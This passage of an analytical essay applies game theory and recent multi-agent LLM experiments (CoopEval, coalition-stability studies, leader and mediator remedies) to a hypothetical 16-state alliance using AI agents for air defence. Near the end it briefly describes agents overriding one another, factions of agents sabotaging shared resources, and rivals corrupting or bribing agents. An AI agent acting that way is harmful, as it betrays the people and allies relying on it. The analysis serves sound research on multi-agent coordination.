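In the last case, three members are enough to make contributing worthwhile, so the coalition stops at three, although full cooperation would be worth 25 to everyone. Similarly, in Barrett's model of environmental treaties, a treaty can have many members only when cooperation brings little benefit. Raising the total benefit increased contributions in experiments with people, but it does not enlarge this kind of coalition.

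When n is even, a coalition of exactly half the agents only breaks even. If the members insist on a gain, 3 agents contribute in the alliance of 4 and gain 0.5 each, while 9 contribute in the alliance of 16 and gain 0.125 each. These figures may be optimistic, because the test considers one departure at a time and assumes nobody replaces the leaver. A member of the coalition of 9 might leave, hoping that one of the 7 outsiders would take its place.

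### Stability among language models

Agents may also leave one team for another or break away as a group. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* therefore distinguishes several kinds of stability. An arrangement of agents into teams is Nash-stable if no agent would rather join another team or work alone. It is individually stable if no agent can move to a team it prefers without making a member of that team worse off. It is core-stable if no group can make all its members better off by breaking away.

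Sometimes no arrangement meets these conditions. Riker's five states could divide their revenue as they liked, but they had no core-stable arrangement because the excluded states could always tempt a member away. A Nash-stable arrangement does not always exist either.

Guo's (2026) doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon*, reports that groups of language-model agents formed Nash-stable coalitions 73.2% of the time, compared with 58.4% and 41.8% under two baseline methods. The 73.2% rate combines groups of 4, 8 and 16 agents, so it cannot show whether larger groups were less stable.

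Guo's theoretical guarantee does weaken with size. It is 1 − nε − η, where n is the number of agents, ε is an agent's chance of not making the best choice it can work out, and η allows for other errors. In separate strategy games, ε was 0.127 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.157 for GPT-4. With the Claude value, the guarantee is at most 49% for 4 agents, and there is none for 8 or more. A 50% guarantee for 16 agents would require an ε of about 0.03.

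A group can still succeed without the guarantee, because the formula adds up every agent's chance of error as though any single error would ruin the outcome. The models are also old, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes. A more basic limitation is that Nash stability here covers only which team an agent prefers to belong to. It doesn't test whether an agent would stay outside and benefit from a coalition's efforts, which is the problem in the treaty model.

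### Rules that make contributing pay

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that repetition, reputation, contracts and mediators can each make full cooperation an equilibrium, so that no player gains by breaking it. Repetition and reputation do this only if further rounds are likely enough. But none of these rules removes the equilibrium in which everybody withholds cooperation, so a group still has to settle on the cooperative one.

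When the same agents interact repeatedly, a larger group needs only a little more patience to keep cooperating, as the discount-factor condition showed, but its members must make far fewer errors if one lapse can end cooperation. When partners change, agents rely on reputation instead, so they need to know how their new partners behaved towards others. They may also need to know whether a past refusal to cooperate was a justified response to a cheat.

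That second kind of information grows quickly with the number of partners. If an agent meets 15 partners per round and checks the last three rounds of each, it reads 45 records. To judge those records, it may also need the last three rounds of everyone its partners met, which adds 2,025 more. With one partner per round, the figures are 3 and 9. An alliance with fixed members avoids most of this because one shared table can hold everyone's record.

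Someone has to pay for punishment. With k = 2, an agent saves 1 − 2/n by withholding its contribution, so a fine just above that amount removes the temptation. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, 1 token spent on a fine takes away 3, so the punisher pays about a third of the fine. If the fine restores one contribution per round, the punisher gains 2/n per round and recovers its cost after (n−2)/6 rounds. In a large group, each agent would therefore rather leave the punishing to someone else. The members could share the cost, but they would then need a rule that makes each of them pay its share.

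A contract can make contributing each agent's best choice whatever the others do. In the version that Tewolde and colleagues use for their proof, every agent that cooperates collects a payment from each of the others. If everyone cooperates, the payments cancel out. With k = 2, each payment has to exceed (1 − 2/n)/(n−1), so the required payment shrinks as the group grows. But if the contract can start without an agent, that agent may prefer not to sign, as in the treaty model.

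A mediator decides for the agents that delegate to it, under a plan that everyone knows in advance. It can promise to contribute for all 16 members if all of them delegate, and to contribute nothing otherwise. Each agent then gets 2 by delegating and 1 by refusing. The mediator is bound to carry out its threat to stop contributing, but the treaty coalition could not make the same threat believable with more than 9 members, because the others would still gain by continuing to contribute after one left.

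Requiring all 16 agents to delegate to the mediator is fragile, since one broken connection halts everything. The mediator could instead act whenever at least 14 delegate, which tolerates two failures but also lets two agents free-ride. If all 16 have delegated, any one of them can gain 0.875 by withdrawing, because the rest continue without it. A second agent also has reason to withdraw. The remaining 14 then gain 0.75 each, and the mediator would stop if any of them withdrew.

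The table compares the demands of these rules when k = 2. Its first row assumes grim trigger and a 1% chance of error per agent and round, and its last row assumes that each agent independently accepts a proposal 97% of the time:

| Requirement | 4 agents | 16 agents | 64 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition: discount factor | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| Punishment: rounds until a lone punisher recovers its cost | 0.3 | 2.3 | 10.3 |
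| Contract: payment from each other agent | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Contract or mediator: chance that everyone accepts | 89% | 61% | 14% |

Contracts work well in large coalitions once they are in force, but getting every agent to accept one becomes harder as the coalition grows. A bloc of 64 agents would need to let them try again after a refusal, or let the principals accept the contract before deploying their agents.

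### Contracts and mediators in practice

Tewolde and colleagues tested the four rules on six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. They told every agent to maximise its own points and ran every combination of models three times. The agents played four games:

- In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating cost a player 1 and gave the other player 2.
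- In the public goods game, three players paid into a pot that grew by half.
- In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers chose prices, and each had a reason to undercut the other slightly.
- In the trust game, one player decided whether to invest with another, who decided whether to share the returns.

Under repetition, agents kept the same partners and saw the last three rounds. Under reputation, partners changed every round, and agents saw their new partners' recent history. In one version, they also saw the histories of those partners' own partners. Under contracts and mediation, agents wrote proposals, voted on them and then decided whether to accept the winning proposal.

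The table shows how much of the possible gain from full cooperation the agents achieved, where 0% means that they earned what they would if everyone defected:

| Rule | All four games | Prisoner's dilemma, 2 players | Public goods, 3 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 10% | 3% |
| Reputation, with longer histories | 23% | 36% | 10% |
| Reputation, partners' own history only | 32% | 41% | 17% |
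| Repetition | 59% | 77% | 33% |
| Mediation | 70% | 83% | 47% |
| Contracts | 80% | 84% | 88% |

Repeated play raised cooperation much less when partners changed, and giving the agents more information reduced cooperation further. Contrary to the theory of reputation, the agents cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history. An alliance with permanent members should come closer to the cooperation found with fixed partners, while one that assembles a new task force for each mission might get the weaker cooperation found with changing partners.

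The last two columns hint at the effect of group size. On a scale where each player gets 0 if everyone defects and 1 if everyone cooperates, a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator gets −1 in both games. The incentives are therefore the same, but repetition and mediation were much less effective with three players than with two, while contracts were no less effective.

One reason may be that adding a third player makes it more likely that the group includes an unreliable model. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the winning mediator. If each player is equally likely to be any of the six models, 44% of pairs, 30% of groups of three and almost no groups of 16 would contain neither of those two. The games also had different descriptions, so comparing two players with three provides weak evidence about a bloc of 16.

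Tewolde and colleagues then simulated users who gradually moved to the models that earned more. Cooperation rose to at least 99% under repetition, mediation and contracts, but fell to about 2% without a rule. In Willis and colleagues' simulation, copying successful users destroyed cooperation in groups of 64. Their games also repeated, but the groups were much larger and players could not see which member had withheld.

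A contract that raises the group's total can still leave a member worse off. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected, while Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78. The Claude figure is very uncertain, but Tewolde and colleagues also describe the model as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. A state whose agent signed such a contract might well leave the alliance once it saw the results.

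### Leaders, priorities and unread messages

Contracts and mediators deal with agents that gain by withholding, but they do not help agents that would cooperate but fail to set priorities or read their messages. Paliskara and colleagues tried several remedies for those failures in their four environments.

One experiment gave agents sharing a computing budget a leader with no jobs of its own. In some runs, only the leader could change the agents' jobs. In others, the agents kept control of their jobs and the leader advised them, although their users had told them to follow its decisions. In every version and at every team size, teams with a leader outscored leaderless teams, by 13 to 57 percentage points of the best possible score.

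When the researchers also told the leader to rank jobs strictly by value, teams of 4 and 8 did better than the single coordinator that served every user, but teams of 16 did not. The comparison favours the leader, because the researchers told it to decide early and put the budget where it would do the most good, while the coordinator's instructions ended with a request to do its best for everyone.

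A leader did not help everywhere. In the merge queue, teams with a leader reached 97% of the best possible value when every agent also knew the release manager's order of priority and the leader announced at the start which fix to drop. But Opus 5 agents did about as well without a leader if they knew the order, and so did Sonnet 5 agents if they also knew that the last fix had to be dropped. The high scores seem to have come mostly from telling agents the priorities.

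In the clinic, the best remedy was to tell every agent not to offer urgent patients an alternative to a same-day visit, to act on information from other callers such as relatives, and to book before ending the call. With these instructions, leaderless teams of up to 52 agents beat their coordinators, which had not received them.

In the personal assistant environment, the researchers reran orders that had failed to honour a user's request. Letting only a leader place the order made almost no difference. A check in the software that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages rescued many more:

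| Environment and remedy | Opus 5 without | Opus 5 with | Sonnet 5 without | Sonnet 5 with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge queue: stated order, leader and early cut | 81% | 97% | 78% | 97% |
| Clinic: three booking instructions | 71% | 95% | 65% | 92% |
| Group orders that had failed: unread-message check | 46% | 73% | 30% | 62% |

The last row shows the share of failed orders that succeeded on the second attempt. Nearly half of the Opus 5 orders succeeded without any remedy, so only the improvement over that rate can be attributed to the check. Written rules against ordering early and overriding other agents also helped, but the teams still did much worse than with the coordinator. The advantage of building a rule into the software is that agents cannot overlook it.

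Each remedy addressed a particular failure, so an alliance would have to know why its agents were failing before choosing a remedy. For air defence, it could rank the sites to protect before an attack and have the software block an agent from launching an interceptor until it has read its allies' latest messages. The block would need a time limit, or a flood of messages could stop the defence altogether.

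The agents in these experiments also could not leave, and the users had agreed to the leader. The experiments show how a leader can organise a willing group, but not whether 16 states would accept one. A state whose city came last in the ranking might tell its agent to ignore the order.

### Dividing the alliance into smaller groups

An alliance of 16 could split into four groups of 4, each responsible for its own region. If each group has a separate pot with k = 2, the marginal return rises from 0.125 to 0.5. Under the treaty test, 3 members of each group then contribute, or 12 in the whole alliance, compared with 9 in a single pot. Each contributor gains 0.5 instead of 0.125.

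Errors also do less damage when 16 agents are split into four groups. With grim trigger and a 1% chance of error per agent per round, 16 agents sharing one pot stop cooperating after about 7 rounds on average. A group of 4 lasts about 25 rounds, and its collapse leaves the other three groups intact. The split also reduces the number of pairwise connections to maintain from 120 to 30, with 24 inside the groups and 6 between their representatives.

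The higher return depends on the good being local. A short-range interceptor battery may protect only one region, but a satellite that warns all 16 states returns the same eighth of a unit to its owner for each unit contributed, however the alliance arranges its agents. The division could also reduce the total benefit of goods that more members could have shared, which was the main advantage of large groups in Isaac and colleagues' experiments.

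Subgroups are also less useful when their work depends on other subgroups. The LessWrong post *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent* reports that Anthropic's agents found coordination much harder when they relied on each other's work, and that suggesting teams for programming, art and playtesting did little to help the groups building a game.

### What the rules cost when there is a rival

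A leader gives the rival a single target. If only the leader can move interceptors, disabling it leaves the bloc unable to move them, and corrupting it may be worse. Nakamura and colleagues found that a faction did much more damage when it included the agent in charge of shared resources. An advisory leader is safer because the other agents can still act without it, and having one also improved results in the computing-budget experiment. The bloc would still need to decide in advance who takes over if it loses its leader.

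Rules that make every member pivotal also let a rival wipe out the coalition's gains by bribing one member. Under a mediator that requires all 16 agents to delegate, a member that refuses loses 1, so a rival could pay one member slightly more than 1 to refuse and destroy a total gain of 16. In the alliance of 4, the same payment would destroy a gain of only 4. Requiring fewer members to delegate protects the bloc against a few bribes only if the spare members stay, and they have a reason to leave even without a bribe.

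A contract needs someone to enforce it and a way to compensate the losers. Software can enforce a transfer of money or computing time between agents, but such a transfer can't compensate a state for a lost city. Tewolde and colleagues make the same point about contracts in general, since one party may value a transferred item less than the other does. Allies may also disagree about who should run the enforcement software, especially if it can take control of their weapons.

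Rules that keep a coalition together may make the conflict between blocs more destructive. In the intergroup prisoner's dilemma, each bloc has a reason to adopt a mediator that gets all its members to contribute fully. If both blocs do, their efforts cancel, and every agent ends with 0 instead of the 1 it would have kept if neither bloc could get its members to contribute.

The same kind of rule could limit the conflict between blocs. A mediator for both could promise to withhold everyone's contribution if every agent on both sides delegates to it, and to contribute in full on behalf of the rest if any agent refuses. With two blocs of 4, each of the eight agents would keep its 1. But both blocs would have to trust the mediator to see every contribution and to act against either side. They would also have to agree on the mediator, whereas members of a single alliance can choose an enforcer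 that favours their side.
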